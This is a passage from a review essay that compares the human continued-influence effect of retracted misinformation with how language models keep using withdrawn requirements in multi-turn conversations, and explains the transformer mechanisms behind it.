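If a retrieval account is based only on familiarity, repeating the old cause in a reminder should have made students rely on it more. They relied on it less with the reminder, although they mentioned it more often when asked what had caused the event (in 65% of stories, compared with 53% without the reminder). But they were also more likely to mention that the story had changed (53% against 32%), and on the retrieval account, better recall of the correction should reduce reliance on the old cause.

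In this experiment, working memory, the limited capacity to hold and manipulate information in mind, did not predict how much students relied on the old cause. Wong and colleagues count this against the idea that people fail to combine a claim with its correction, because combining them should draw on working memory, and people with more of it should therefore rely less on the old cause. But the two tests of working memory were unreliable. Comparing one half of each test with the other gave reliability estimates of only 0.31 and 0.35, where 1 would be perfect. Such noisy measures can easily miss a real relationship, and earlier studies of working memory disagree with one another.

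Reading ability did matter, as stronger readers reduced their reliance on the old cause more after a correction. This fits the updating account, because skilled readers are better at building a coherent picture from a text. But they also recalled the corrections better, as the retrieval account requires. Every correction in this experiment supplied a new cause, so the experiment couldn't test whether people keep relying on a false cause to avoid a gap in their explanation.

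### Whether people believe the retraction

Researchers usually check whether participants noticed the correction, which doesn't show whether they believed it. *Source reliability and the continued influence effect of misinformation* (Madsen, Connor Desai and Pilditch, 2019) reports that Guillory and Geraci found distrust of the source to be a primary reason people disbelieved a retraction. O'Rear and Radvansky (2020) likewise attributed part of the continued influence effect to readers who did not accept the retraction.

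The waterworks experiment also offers some support for the distrust account, because people gave less weight to a retraction from a blogger with a poor record when they knew about that record in time. But in many experiments readers know little about the source of the retraction. In the waterworks experiment, people who knew nothing yet about the accuser believed the accusation about as much as those who knew it came from a reliable journalist. If people also trust an unknown source of a retraction about as much as a reliable one, their doubts must come from something else, perhaps the contradiction itself.

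Explaining how the error came about might remove such doubts. Connor Desai and Reimers (2022), in *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*, tested this with 365 people, who read the fire story as a series of tweets from one news outlet. One group read a plain correction. Two others read a correction that also explained the false claim, as an honest mistake for one group and a deliberate lie for the other. A fourth group read no correction and blamed the paint and gas about three times as often as any other group.

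Neither explanation worked better than the plain correction, although the estimates don't rule out a benefit. People who read about an honest mistake blamed the paint and gas 0.89 times as often as those who read the plain correction, with an interval from 0.56 to 1.32. A second experiment, with 158 people and two stories, also found no advantage for either explanation. The 1994 fire experiment had provided only weak evidence that such explanations help.

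In the first experiment, between 23% and 28% of each corrected group reported the correction and still blamed the paint and gas at least once. In the second, the figure was between 50% and 81% for the fire and between 18% and 25% for the van crash. With only about 20 people in each group, these percentages are rough. The higher figures for the fire may also be partly due to an added message that listed flammable substances among the usual causes of industrial fires. Still, the gap between the two stories is large, and none of the three accounts explains why people would find it easier to stop blaming a drunk driver than to stop blaming gas cylinders.

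Connor Desai and Reimers conclude that their results fit neither memory account, since a more detailed correction should be easier to build into the picture of the event and to recall. The results don't support a simple version of the distrust account either, but an explanation can also create new doubts. If one person in the story lied, readers may wonder whether the person correcting the lie is any more honest. An explanation that makes both the claim and its correction less believable could have no overall effect.

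### When it is rational to keep some belief

Not fully believing a retraction can be reasonable. Connor Desai, Pilditch and Madsen (2020), in *The rational continued influence of misinformation*, object that existing theories treat continued influence as the product of a biased process. Their argument rests on Bayes' theorem, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence. The theorem is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

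odds after = odds before × (probability of the evidence if true / probability of the evidence if false)

Suppose a warehouse burns down, and the odds of arson before any news are 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. A newspaper then reports arson. If such a report is 8 times as likely after arson as after an accident, the odds rise to 8 to 4, or 67%.

The newspaper later retracts the report. Suppose it retracts 90% of its false reports but also 30% of its true ones, perhaps because a witness backs out or a lawyer complains. A retraction is then a third as likely if the report was true as it is if the report was false. The final odds are

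1/4 × 8 × 30/90 = 2/3

Odds of 2 to 3 are a probability of 40%. That is twice the initial 20%, although the reader has made no error in reasoning. The share of influence that survives the correction is R = (40 − 20)/(67 − 20) = 0.43, which is not far from the rule of thumb of one half. So a surviving influence of this size does not by itself show that people are being irrational.

How much belief should remain depends on how well retractions distinguish false reports from true ones. For the probability to return to 20%, the newspaper would have to retract only about 11% of its true reports. Belief should also return to 20% if the reporter admits to inventing the story without knowing anything about the fire, because the report was then never evidence of arson. In the typical experiment, however, the retraction is another report that could also be wrong.

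Madsen and colleagues modelled this kind of reasoning with a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables and the probabilities that link them. The network includes the hypothesis, the original report, the retraction and the reliability of the sources. It assumes that whoever issues the retraction knows about the original report. With probabilities based on participants' ratings, the hypothesis was still more probable after the retraction than at the start, while the estimated reliability of the sources fell.

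In their model, continued influence is irrational only if the two sources are entirely independent. The simplest such case is two equally reliable witnesses who contradict each other without knowing what the other said. Their statements cancel out, so a listener's belief should return to where it started.

It is less clear whether people actually reason like this. Many of the 101 participants in the study by Connor Desai and colleagues accepted the assumptions that make some continued influence rational. On average, they also lowered their trust in sources that contradicted each other. But very few could carry out the full calculation that the model requires.

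In the earlier conference paper by Madsen and colleagues, participants who had read a retraction still agreed more with statements that fitted the false claim than people who had never read the claim. Yet they rated the claim itself less probable than the model prescribed, so by that measure they gave it up too readily. The comparison with the model is uncertain because its starting values were inferred from a different group's answers.

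Some of the other results are also hard to explain as rational caution. Under Bayes' theorem, a source's record counts equally whether people learn of it before or after reading the statement, but in the waterworks experiment people who learned of it afterwards seemed to ignore it. Some retractions also have almost no effect. In the 1993 fire experiment, about 92% of the influence survived the plain denial. A reader with the beliefs in the arson example would keep that much only if they thought the newspaper retracted about 76% of its true reports, compared with 90% of its false ones. The comparison is loose because counts of inferences are not probabilities, but few people can think retractions are that unreliable.

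### How the accounts can hold together

Hey and colleagues note that the retrieval and updating accounts don't exclude each other, and distrust is compatible with both. Readers who only half believe a retraction have little reason to revise their whole understanding of the event. Whatever remains of the old understanding can then come to mind when they are next asked about the event, even if they have forgotten why they doubted the retraction.

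Different readers of the same story can also keep relying on a retracted claim for different reasons. In the first experiment with tweets, between 13% and 20% of each corrected group didn't recall the correction when asked. Those people may have forgotten it or never taken it in, but that doesn't explain why others recalled it and still blamed the paint and gas. A group average combines both groups.

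Nobody has yet established how much each kind of failure contributes. That would require an experiment that measures, in the same people, how far they believe the retraction when they read it, how they picture the event afterwards, and whether they think of the retraction as they answer. The waterworks experiment measured only how people pictured the event, and most other studies measured only what people recalled and concluded at the end.

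Knowing why retractions fail would help in choosing a remedy. If people fail to retrieve the retraction, a reminder just before they make a decision should help. A reminder would do little for someone who remembers the retraction but doesn't believe it. That person needs better evidence that the claim was wrong.

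## Withdrawn requirements still affect what models produce

Researchers testing language models usually set a task rather than use a news report like the warehouse fire. They change one of the task's requirements partway through and check the final answer against the requirements that remain. A program can often do the checking, so researchers can run thousands of conversations. But they can't tell from a wrong answer alone what caused it.

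Most of the experiments meet only one or two of the three criteria for a human-like effect: the earlier text influenced the output, the correction registered, and the output after the correction still differed from the output for a prompt of matched length.

### A proposal the user accepts or rejects

Chen and colleagues made the closest comparison, using a set of 414 tasks called Intent-Eval. The tasks cover school mathematics, short programs, database queries and tool calls (where the model fills in the inputs of a software function). A simulated user gives the details over several messages, and only the model's last answer counts.

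In one of the mathematics tasks, a chef buys 4 bags of onions. Each bag weighs 50 pounds and a pound costs $1.50, so the chef spends $300. Once the user has mentioned the 4 bags, the conversation takes one of four courses:

- **Original:** the user goes straight on to the weight and the price.
- **Neutral:** the user first asks two questions about the number of bags, such as how it enters the calculation. The answer is still $300.
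- **Retained:** the user suggests that the chef bought 2 bags, and in the next message writes "Ignore that revision." The original requirement stays, and so does the answer of $300.
- **Revised:** the user makes the same suggestion and then accepts it, so the answer becomes $150.

The message with the decision never repeats a number, so the model has to look back to find the one that applies. Chen and colleagues also put each task into a single message, with and without the proposal. The table gives the average accuracy of eight models in percent.

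| Version of the task | One message | Several messages |
|---|---|---|
| Original task | 91.73 | 55.43 |
| Original task with two neutral questions | not tested | 51.00 |
| Changed task, stated directly | 90.85 | not tested |
| Proposal made and accepted | 85.11 | 49.88 |
| Proposal made and rejected | 84.21 | 47.37 |

Spreading the original task over several messages lowers performance by 36.30 points, while a rejected proposal lowers it by 3.63 points more than two neutral questions do. Users who want fewer errors would gain much more from stating the whole task at once than from avoiding proposals they might later reject.

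The single-message results are in some ways better evidence that the proposal itself lowers accuracy. The changed tasks are barely harder than the originals when stated directly. But when a message gives the original task and then proposes a change, accuracy falls by 5.74 points if the message accepts the change and by 7.52 points if it rejects it. In the onion task, the rejected version adds only a few short sentences, so length is unlikely to explain the loss. However, those sentences are odd at the end of a mathematics problem, and the oddness might have lowered accuracy, since there was no equally odd but harmless version for comparison.

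All eight models did worse when a single message contained a rejected proposal, losing between 0.7 and 20.3 points. These prompts contain no earlier replies, so the losses can't come from a model building on an answer it gave before the rejection.

### Which models lose the most

The average drop of 3.63 points varied widely between models. After a rejected proposal, the eight models together solved 120 fewer tasks than after neutral questions, out of 3,312 attempts in each condition. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, account for 97 of the 120. The average drop for the other six is 0.9 points, and Claude Sonnet 5 did better after a rejection (58.2%) than after neutral questions (54.1%).

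Part of the reason is that neutral questions lowered scores surprisingly far in the coding tasks, where the requirement under discussion was a function's name. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 88% of these tasks in the Original condition, 81% after a rejected new name, and only 58% after neutral questions about the name. It is unclear why. With coding excluded, the six larger models score 3.7 points lower after a rejected proposal than after neutral questions. So the extra harm occurs in larger models too, but its size depends heavily on what counts as neutral talk.

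Coding also produced the strongest results. GPT-5.6 Luna solved 93% of the coding tasks in the Original condition and 85% after a rejection, while DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 95% and 93%. Chen and colleagues suggest that recent progress in coding through conversation may have made models more robust at coding. The models were less robust in the other areas. In mathematics, GPT-5.6 Luna's score fell from 76.70% to 62.14% after a rejection.

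### Old values in wrong answers

If rejected proposals cause errors because models treat them as still in force, the rejected values should appear in the wrong answers. Chen and colleagues examined tasks that a model solved in the Original condition but failed in another condition, using ten models. After a rejection, the rejected value appeared in 446 of 748 new errors (59.63%). After an accepted change, the old value appeared in 201 of 649 (30.97%).

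In some cases, the error clearly comes from a value the user had withdrawn. One task says that Jairus earns $0.80 per task and Jenny $0.50, and asks how much more Jairus earns over 20 tasks. The user proposed raising Jairus's rate to $0.90 and then rejected the idea, but GPT-5.6 Luna still used $0.90 and answered $8 instead of $6. In another task, the user raised a car payment from 20% to 21% of a $2,400 paycheck, but Claude Sonnet 5 still subtracted 20%.

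The percentages are weaker evidence than these examples. The automatic check covered the whole final response, including explanations and code comments, so it would also count responses that mentioned the rejected value only to dismiss it. We would also need to know how often the value appears in correct answers. Many of the 748 errors are probably unrelated to the proposal. The accuracy figures imply that about 345 answers changed in the opposite direction, from wrong to right, so much of the change between conditions is ordinary variation.

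Still, a bias towards the most recent number could explain the difference between the two percentages. That number is correct after a change is accepted but wrong after a proposal is rejected, so a model with this bias would do well on replacements and badly on rejected proposals.

Repeated rejections reduce accuracy further. Chen and colleagues had the user propose and reject up to four different changes to the same requirement, in 372 tasks with four models. Accuracy fell by 20.77 points, from 47.58% to 26.81%, compared with 8.13 points for an equal number of neutral messages. The first rejection lowered accuracy by 15.39 points, and the fourth made no further difference. Three of the four models have only 7 or 8 billion weights, so the figures may overstate the effect in stronger models. However, six additional models also lost more accuracy on average from repeated rejections than from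 neutral messages.

The influence also does not fade as the conversation continues. When the user followed a single rejection with eight neutral messages, accuracy in the same four models fell by another 2.72 points.

### Conversations with many changes

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, put more withdrawn content into each conversation. Their benchmark, IntentFlux, starts from a task with a known solution and builds a conversation that arrives at it indirectly, with the user adding, deleting and replacing requirements.

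The benchmark has two kinds of misleading content. A variant is a value that the user later replaces, such as a programming language. A decoy is an extra requirement that the user later withdraws. The researchers kept a decoy only if obeying it would change the grade, so they could detect when a model followed one.

They compared these conversations with a clean condition that gives the final task directly. The table shows the percentage of 125 tasks on which each model got full marks. In a larger set of tasks built to the same rules, the easy conversations averaged about one replaced value and 0.6 withdrawn requirements, and the hard ones averaged 2.2 replaced values and 2.5 withdrawn requirements.

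| Model | Clean | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.2 | 34.4 | 24.0 | 18.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 58.4 | 36.8 | 37.6 | 20.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63.2 | 38.4 | 32.0 | 26.4 |
| GLM 5.2 | 57.6 | 36.8 | 30.4 | 23.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.8 | 37.6 | 26.4 | 22.4 |
| HY3 | 59.2 | 32.8 | 30.4 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 64.0 | 44.8 | 31.2 | 19.2 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 59.2 | 28.8 | 24.0 | 23.2 |

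The models lost between 34.4 and 44.8 points in the hard conversations. An audit recovered the intended final requirements for 95% of the tasks, so ambiguity can explain only a little of the drop. Conversation length is a more serious confound, because the hard conversations averaged 37 turns and the easy ones 13.

To test the effect of conversation length, Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-122B all the final requirements in the first message and filled the remaining turns with confirmations that nothing had changed. With partial credit, the model scored 0.778 in a single message, 0.734 in this padded conversation, and 0.469 in an equally long conversation where the requirements changed. The extra turns therefore lowered the score by 0.044, and the score was a further 0.265 lower when the requirements changed.

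Withdrawn content may not explain the difference between the padded and changing conversations, because the padded one gives the whole task at the start, while the changing one also reveals parts of it gradually. In Intent-Eval, spreading an unchanged task over several messages caused most of the drop in performance. A fairer control would reveal the requirements at the same pace without withdrawing any.

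The results also differ by type of task. In mathematics, the padded and changing conversations both scored 0.667, so the changes did not lower the score any more than padding did. In one set of short programs, the padded conversation scored 1.000 and the changing one 0.400, though that set has only ten tasks.

In the larger test, which used 627 tasks and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the average score fell from 0.476 in the easy conversations to 0.384 in the hard ones. Only the score for tool calls rose, from 0.657 to 0.705. That is five more successes in 105 tasks, which could be chance. The rise also doesn't mean that changes helped, because in the smaller test the same model got full marks on tool calls 29 to 43 percentage points less often in changing conversations than in the clean condition.

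Zhang and colleagues also read some of the failed conversations and found that agents often correctly left out a requirement the user had deleted. A common mistake in tool calls was to put a new value in the wrong place, such as the wrong input of a function. This is a different failure from keeping the old value, because the model used the new value but applied it incorrectly.

### When the model knows exactly what is wanted

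A model can fail in these conversations because it can't identify which requirements still hold, or because it identifies them but doesn't follow them. Only the second failure would be like the human effect. Zhang and colleagues separated the two causes by giving Qwen3.5-122B a correct list of the final requirements just before its last answer, while leaving the whole conversation in the context.

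On conversations of medium difficulty, the model scored 0.367 without the list, 0.549 with it, and 0.778 in the clean condition. The list therefore closed about 44% of the gap. With the list, the model still scored 0.229 below the clean condition, even though it no longer had to infer anything about the final task.

This is the most suggestive result in IntentFlux, because a model given the correct requirements resembles a reader who remembers the retraction. But it doesn't establish that the withdrawn requirements are responsible. The old conversation also contains the model's earlier replies and requirements scattered over many messages, and either could also distract the model. To isolate the effect of the withdrawn requirements, IntentFlux would have needed to add the same list to an equally long conversation in which the user withdrew nothing.

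In a test with live tools, such as food delivery and travel booking, restating the final requirements removed the measured loss from changing them mid-conversation. Qwen3.5-122B scored 0.697 when it got the final task directly, 0.594 when the requirements changed during the conversation, and 0.720 when the user also restated the final requirements at the end. These are partial-credit scores, and the share of tasks done perfectly was 19% in all three conditions.

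### Revisions compared with other changes

Tack and colleagues tested three kinds of change separately, so that the harm done by a revision could be measured by itself. The user either revealed a detail late, revised an earlier detail, or switched to a related task. They built each conversation backwards from an existing test, so that it ended with the original task and could be scored in the original way.

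The table shows GPT 5.5's accuracy in percent. Each kind of change occurs twice in a conversation, and the last column combines all three kinds.

| Type of task | One message | Late details | Revisions | Task switches | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 99.0 | 96.0 | 97.0 | 87.5 | 80.5 |
| Database queries | 80.0 | 76.0 | 77.0 | 65.0 | 71.0 |
| Search | 65.0 | 46.0 | 61.0 | 62.0 | 57.0 |
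| Coding | 86.0 | 80.0 | 90.0 | 82.0 | 80.0 |

Revisions alone lowered GPT 5.5's score by only 2 to 4 points in three of the areas, and in coding its score rose by 4. The coding test has 50 tasks, so that rise amounts to two tasks and could easily be chance. Late details lowered the score much more than revisions did in search, as did task switches in mathematics and database queries.

In the coding tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 86% to 84% with all three kinds of change, and DeepSeek V3.2 stayed at 76%. GPT 5.1 fell from 72% to 62% with revisions alone and to zero with all three. But it often used up its 100 tool calls per turn, mostly on looking through files, so the drop to zero is not evidence that it followed old requirements.

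In the SpecPath study by Wu and colleagues, different versions of a conversation end with the same final specification. One of the five tasks involves code that looks up secrets such as passwords. Under the final rules, a missing secret must cause an error if the program requires it, while an optional lookup returns a default value. In one version, the user first asked for different behaviour and then replaced that request with these rules. At least one agent kept the earlier behaviour and failed the test for required secrets.

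Agents met the specification in 81.1% of runs after a replacement and 80.3% after a retraction, compared with 78.8% for the direct version, so neither change lowered the average. These figures are imprecise because they come from only five tasks.

Replacements and retractions didn't lead to unusually many failures in the 100 matched sets either. Replacements led to 8 failures and retractions to 13, compared with 11 when the user merely gave the requirements in two parts and 19 when the user only repeated them.

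The task may have been easier than ordinary work with a coding agent, because the agents saw the whole conversation before writing any code and never had to undo a program built for the old requirement.

### Whether models register the change

Tack and colleagues are among the few who checked whether a model could identify what the user currently wanted. After each turn of the mathematics conversations, they asked GPT 5.1 to state the user's current request, and another model compared its statement with the correct one. GPT 5.1's statement was right 98% of the time after one revision and 96% after two. In the main test with two revisions, GPT 5.1 solved 96.5% of the problems.

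GPT 5.1 nearly always registered the revisions and acted on them. After two task switches, however, it stated the current request correctly only 82% of the time, which suggests that much of the harm from switches comes from losing track of the task. Neither result resembles the human pattern in which someone can repeat a correction and still reason from the old claim.

In longer tasks, an agent has more opportunity to notice a change without carrying it out. *DynaRev* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, as web-browsing agents on 181 tasks in which the user added or overrode requirements partway through. A judge model checked whether the agent's next few actions fitted the new instruction, and a separate check covered the final result.

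The agents' next actions fitted the new instruction in 67% to 69% of cases, but a good first reaction only weakly predicted success. When Claude Opus 5.5 reacted appropriately, it ended up meeting 67.7% of the requirements the instruction had introduced or changed, compared with 62.8% when it didn't. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the figures were 58.7% and 46.5%.

An agent can thus start to follow a correction and still finish with a result that violates it. However, these figures include plain additions, which replace no earlier requirement, and an agent can also fail because a website is hard to use or it runs out of steps. The team compared changing tasks with fixed ones only for additions, so the experiment can't show how much harm the overridden requirements did.

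### Whether models still obey the old requirement

Accuracy measures continued influence only indirectly, because it counts every mistake, whatever its cause. Two studies test for the influence of the old content itself.

*Lost with a Map* (2026) tests each of eight models on 214 matched pairs of conversations. Both conversations in a pair contain the same earlier value in the same place, and only the closing message determines whether that value still holds or a new one has replaced it. The researchers intervened on the passage with the earlier value and measured how much the model's support for the competing values shifted.

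The average shift was 14.66 on their scale when the value was still current and 6.31 when it had been superseded. Interventions on random passages of the same length had almost no effect. Replacing a value weakened its influence in all eight models, but on average a good part of it remained. This remaining influence does not necessarily change the answer, because it can make the old value slightly more likely while the model still outputs the new one.

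Zhu (2026), in *Dead text or binding clause?*, measured behaviour directly with 67 short programming tasks. The user demanded that every solution include several empty, useless functions, then later withdrew one of these demands. A program checked whether the final code still defined the function it had required.

This design comes close to the full comparison that psychologists use. Models nearly always included the functions while the demand was in force. A model that was never given the demand would almost never write the same function, so the baseline is close to zero even without a conversation of matched length. The share of programs that still contain the function is therefore roughly R, the share of the influence that survives the correction.

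Qwen3-8B, a small model, included the withdrawn function much more often when the user had demanded more functions. When unrelated messages separated the demands from the withdrawal, the withdrawn function appeared in 1.1% of programs with two demands, 23.8% with five and 40.3% with eight. The problem appeared right after the withdrawal and didn't grow as the conversation continued, so gradual forgetting is an unlikely cause. In a pilot test, the model rarely left out functions that were still required, so it probably hadn't merely confused which one to drop.

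Some of the programs even defined the withdrawn function next to a comment that it had been removed. These programs are the closest parallel in the experiments to a person who reports the retraction and then blames the paint and gas.

Two stronger models, Qwen3-Max and Kimi K2.7 Code, never made this mistake in about 600 attempts each, which puts their true rate below roughly half a percent. But an empty function is easy to leave out because nothing else in the program depends on it. When a pay rate is rejected, the model has to restore the earlier rate and use it throughout the calculation, which is harder, and even GPT-5.6 Luna sometimes used the wrong rate.

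## Why the corrected text stays active in the context

When Qwen3-8B wrote a withdrawn function next to a comment about its removal, the model had registered the withdrawal, but the original request still influenced the code. Both can happen at once because of how these models process and store text.

### What a later message cannot change

Nearly all chat models are decoder-only transformers. They split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and build a representation of each one, layer by layer. At every layer, each token has three lists of numbers, called its query, key and value. The model compares one token's query with the keys of other tokens, and the better the match, the more of the other token's value it mixes into the first token's representation.

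What a language model computes for a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. Suppose a user writes "Buy 4 bags" and, three messages later, "Make it 2". At the first layer, the result for "4" depends only on that token and its position. At the next layer, it depends on the first-layer results for "4" and the tokens before it, and so on up to the last layer. The correction comes later, so it does not affect any of these calculations. *Knowledge Packs* (2026) sets out this argument as a short proof.

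Since later text can't alter the keys and values, the software caches them instead of recomputing them for every new word. The cache entries for "4" therefore don't change after the correction. Diffusion language models, by contrast, refine a whole text over repeated passes and let every token draw on every other, so the representations of earlier tokens keep changing, as *Attention Is All You Need for KV Cache in Diffusion LLMs* (2025) explains.

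The old request can also affect cache entries other than its own. The model processed every message between the request and the correction with "4 bags" in its context, so the entries for those messages may carry some of its influence. In *KVEraser*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen3-8B. They hid two statements giving different "magic numbers" for the same key in a long irrelevant text, and tried to make the model answer as if it had never seen the earlier one.

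Deleting the earlier statement's cache entries and closing the gap did not work reliably, and neither did telling the model to ignore the statement. Deleting the statement and recomputing the cache for everything after it gave nearly perfect answers. This suggests that the later entries had contained enough information from the deleted statement to affect the answer.

Corrections can still help, because the model computes its next word at the last position, which comes after both the old text and the correction and can draw on both. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) provides evidence that large models use such later information. Its paired prompts contained the same evidence but different evaluation dates, so the evidence was still valid in the first prompt but outdated in the second. The experimenters copied the model's internal state at the evaluation date from the first prompt into the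 second.

This moved the model's preference towards the answer that the evidence supported, by 7.82 logits in a Llama model with 70 billion weights and 23.08 in a Qwen model with 72 billion. (Logits are the scores a model gives to possible outputs, and a difference of 7.82 makes one output about 2,500 times as likely as another.) Copying the state at the source's date, which was the same in both prompts, moved the preference by at most 0.04 logits. So a later position can determine whether earlier evidence counts, even though the evidence itself does not change.

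### How old values compete with the current one

The model uses a function called softmax to turn the match scores into weights, which set how much each earlier token contributes. Softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. The weights add up to 1, and none is exactly zero.

*Learning to Forget* (2026) attributes models' trouble with outdated values to this design, in which every cached entry takes part in every calculation, nothing selectively inhibits the stale ones, and together they can outweigh the current one. This is slightly overstated, because stale entries have practically no weight when the current value's score is far enough above theirs.

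A simplified calculation shows how far. Suppose the context contains one current value and k old ones, and the current value's score is 3 higher than each of the others. Its share of the weight is then

e³ / (e³ + k)

The table gives this share for three values of k, along with the lead the current value would need to get 95% of the weight. It is only an illustration, since a real model has many layers and its scores vary.

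| Old values | Share of the current value with a lead of 3 | Lead needed for a share of 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 2.9 |
| 10 | 67% | 5.2 |
| 100 | 17% | 7.5 |

In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) prove a more general result for a one-layer transformer that copies one of the values, each with a probability equal to its weight. Each additional old value lowers the odds of copying the current value instead of an old one, even if the current value's score stays the same. Unrelated text reduces the weight on both but doesn't change these odds. A model could avoid the problem by raising the current value's score relative to the old values' scores as old values accumulate, but it would have to learn to do this.

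Models don't always favour the most recent value either. Many represent position so that the match between two tokens rises and falls with the distance between them, like a sum of waves. Guo and colleagues give an example with a single wave that repeats every 10 tokens. If the current value is 1 token back and the old value is 5 tokens back, the odds are about 6 to 1 in favour of the current value. If both are 5 tokens further back, the odds reverse, although the order of the values hasn't changed. Real models combine many waves and can learn other ways to keep track of order, so they don't necessarily make this mistake.

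### Recalling the latest of many values

In what psychologists call proactive interference, earlier values make it harder to recall the latest one. *Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) adapts a classic test of this effect for language models. The model reads a stream of entries such as "visual art: Braque" and "tools: plunger", in which each category keeps getting new values, and then has to give the latest value for every category. The main experiment randomly mixed entries from 46 categories, with 3 to 400 values per category.

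Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of values, so each doubling lowered it by about the same number of percentage points. The medium-sized and large models started with perfect scores. With 400 values per category, the large models still did fairly well, but all but one of the medium-sized models scored zero. Larger models stayed accurate with more values, while the length of text a model could accept made no significant difference.

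The errors also changed as the number of values grew. With few values, the models made few errors, and the wrong answers were usually values from just before the latest one. With more values, the models began to return much older ones. With the most values, they increasingly gave answers that had never appeared in the stream, although many errors still came from its first few values.

To test whether input length alone explained the decline, Wang and Sun kept the stream the same and changed how many of the 46 categories the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right with two categories and less than 5% right with all 46, so input length can't explain the whole decline. But the number of old values was also constant, which means the test doesn't show that old values caused the decline. Reporting 46 answers is harder than reporting two for other reasons too.

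Guo and colleagues ran a better-controlled test, in which a single variable changed several times and unrelated lines kept the prompt length constant. Qwen2.5-7B was nearly perfect when the variable never changed. In 20-line prompts, its accuracy was 91% when the variable had two old values before its current one and 51% when it had eight. Of 333 wrong answers, 331 were old values of the right variable. GPT-4o returned an old value in 7 of 50 prompts that had 64 old values and 320 lines, but made no mistakes in equally long prompts where the variable never changed.

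Newer models can handle many more old values. With 256 old values, GPT-4o returned one of them in 32 of 36 prompts even when it could reason briefly first, while GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 correctly.

The most recent models failed only on a much harder task, which required tracking items through a log of 2,048 operations that repeatedly moved them between 16 slots. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly named an item's current slot in 9 of 40 cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 18 of 40, although both were always right when given the final state directly. These failures are weaker evidence of interference, because a mistake anywhere in a long chain of moves could make the answer wrong.

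### Telling a model to forget

Wang and Sun also tested whether instructions could reduce the interference. Late in the stream, they inserted a line telling the model to forget all previous updates to a category. With 100 values per category, this raised accuracy by less than 10 percentage points, but lowered it for GPT-4.1 mini. Telling models to focus on the updates that followed also did little.

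The instruction did change which old values the models returned. Errors clustered just before the instruction, among the values the model was supposed to forget. Wang and Sun did not test why, but one possible reason is that the instruction repeats the category name, which gives the final question another strong match right beside the old values.

In some of these tests, the instruction came before the last third of a category's updates, so even a model that followed it perfectly could still have confused the latest value with several older ones. This could explain some of the remaining errors, but not those where the model answered with a value from before the instruction.

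In another version, the models first had to work out where in the text the answer would be. They correctly located it at the end, so they had evidently understood the task, but they still returned wrong values and their accuracy was no better.

Only a staged break in the conversation helped much. To create it, Wang and Sun inserted a question about the current values, a made-up reply attributed to the model, and a new user message announcing further updates. With 150 values per category, Gemini 2.0 Flash then did about as well as it had with 30 to 45 values and no break. Accuracy still fell as more values were added after that. The break works by reducing the influence of everything before it, including anything the user still needs.

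### First values are easier to recall than last ones

Retroactive interference, the opposite of proactive interference, occurs when later information makes earlier information harder to recall. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, 2026) compared the two in 39 models. Each model read the same kind of stream with 46 categories and had to give either the first or the latest value of each.

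With three values per category, the models were right about 94% of the time, whether asked for the first value or the latest. With 300 values, average accuracy was 24.6% for the first value and 3% for the latest. Chattaraj and Raj combined each model's results at all loads into one score for each question. All 39 models scored higher on first values, and the average difference was large (d = 1.73).

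They attribute this to a bias in transformer attention towards early text. Every later token can draw on the early tokens, which could give the early ones disproportionate influence. However, they did not look inside any model, and they acknowledge that the explanation is unconfirmed.

Another possible explanation is the layout of the stream. It apparently opens by listing the first value for each of the 46 categories. The latest values are scattered among other updates near the end. A model could therefore give the first values by copying the opening lines, but would have to search for the latest ones.

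Some individual scores also look strange. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 186.4 for first values, close to the maximum of about 188, and 22.0 for latest values. Chattaraj and Raj's formula gives 22.0 for a model that gets everything right with three values per category and nothing right with ten or more. Interference alone seems unlikely to make a strong reasoning model fail so suddenly, so a problem with its answers or the scoring may have contributed. Claude Opus 4.5 had almost equal scores (178.4 and 170.3), so a large gap is not inevitable in a transformer.

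The studies also differ on which old values models return. In Chattaraj and Raj's test, wrong answers at low loads came mostly from early in the stream, while Wang and Sun found that wrong answers came from just before the latest value. Guo and colleagues also found a preference for recent old values. When there were four old values, Qwen2.5-7B returned the most recent one in 81% of its old-value errors, compared with 25% expected by chance. A general bias towards the start of a text can't explain all of these results.

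Chattaraj and Raj report that more than 97% of wrong retrievals showed no sign of uncertainty. This figure seems to combine both questions, and their other numbers imply about 96% for the latest value alone. They conclude that users would mostly not notice the failures, but in 42.5% of the errors on latest values the model gave no value at all, which a user would notice. The 56.1% in which it gave an old value of the right category are more dangerous because they look like correct answers.

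### Inside a model that gives the old value

A model might return an old value because it no longer represents the current one, or because it still represents the current one but doesn't use it. To find out which, Guo and colleagues used 1,200 conversations in which users changed their preferences for meals, music or ways of learning. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the current preference from the model's internal state just before it answers.

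When the models answered with an old value, the probe still gave the correct current value an average probability of 84.8% in Qwen2.5-7B and 82.2% in Llama-3.1-8B. Probes trained on shuffled labels gave it at most 6.4%. The current value was therefore still available in the model's state, though slightly harder to read than when the model answered correctly. But a probe can find information that the model never uses, so this doesn't show that the model "knew" the right answer in any stronger sense.

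The attention measurements suggest that Qwen2.5-7B has trouble selecting the current value over old ones. Of its combined attention to old and current values, the share going to old values was 19.4 percentage points higher when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. In Llama-3.1-8B, the difference was only 1.2 points and could have been due to chance.

Guo and colleagues then tested for cause and effect. They paired 120 prompts that Qwen2.5-7B had failed with versions it got right, in which the old values belonged to differently named variables. They copied parts of the model's internal state from the successful run into the failed one and measured how much this closed the gap between the two runs in preference for the current value.

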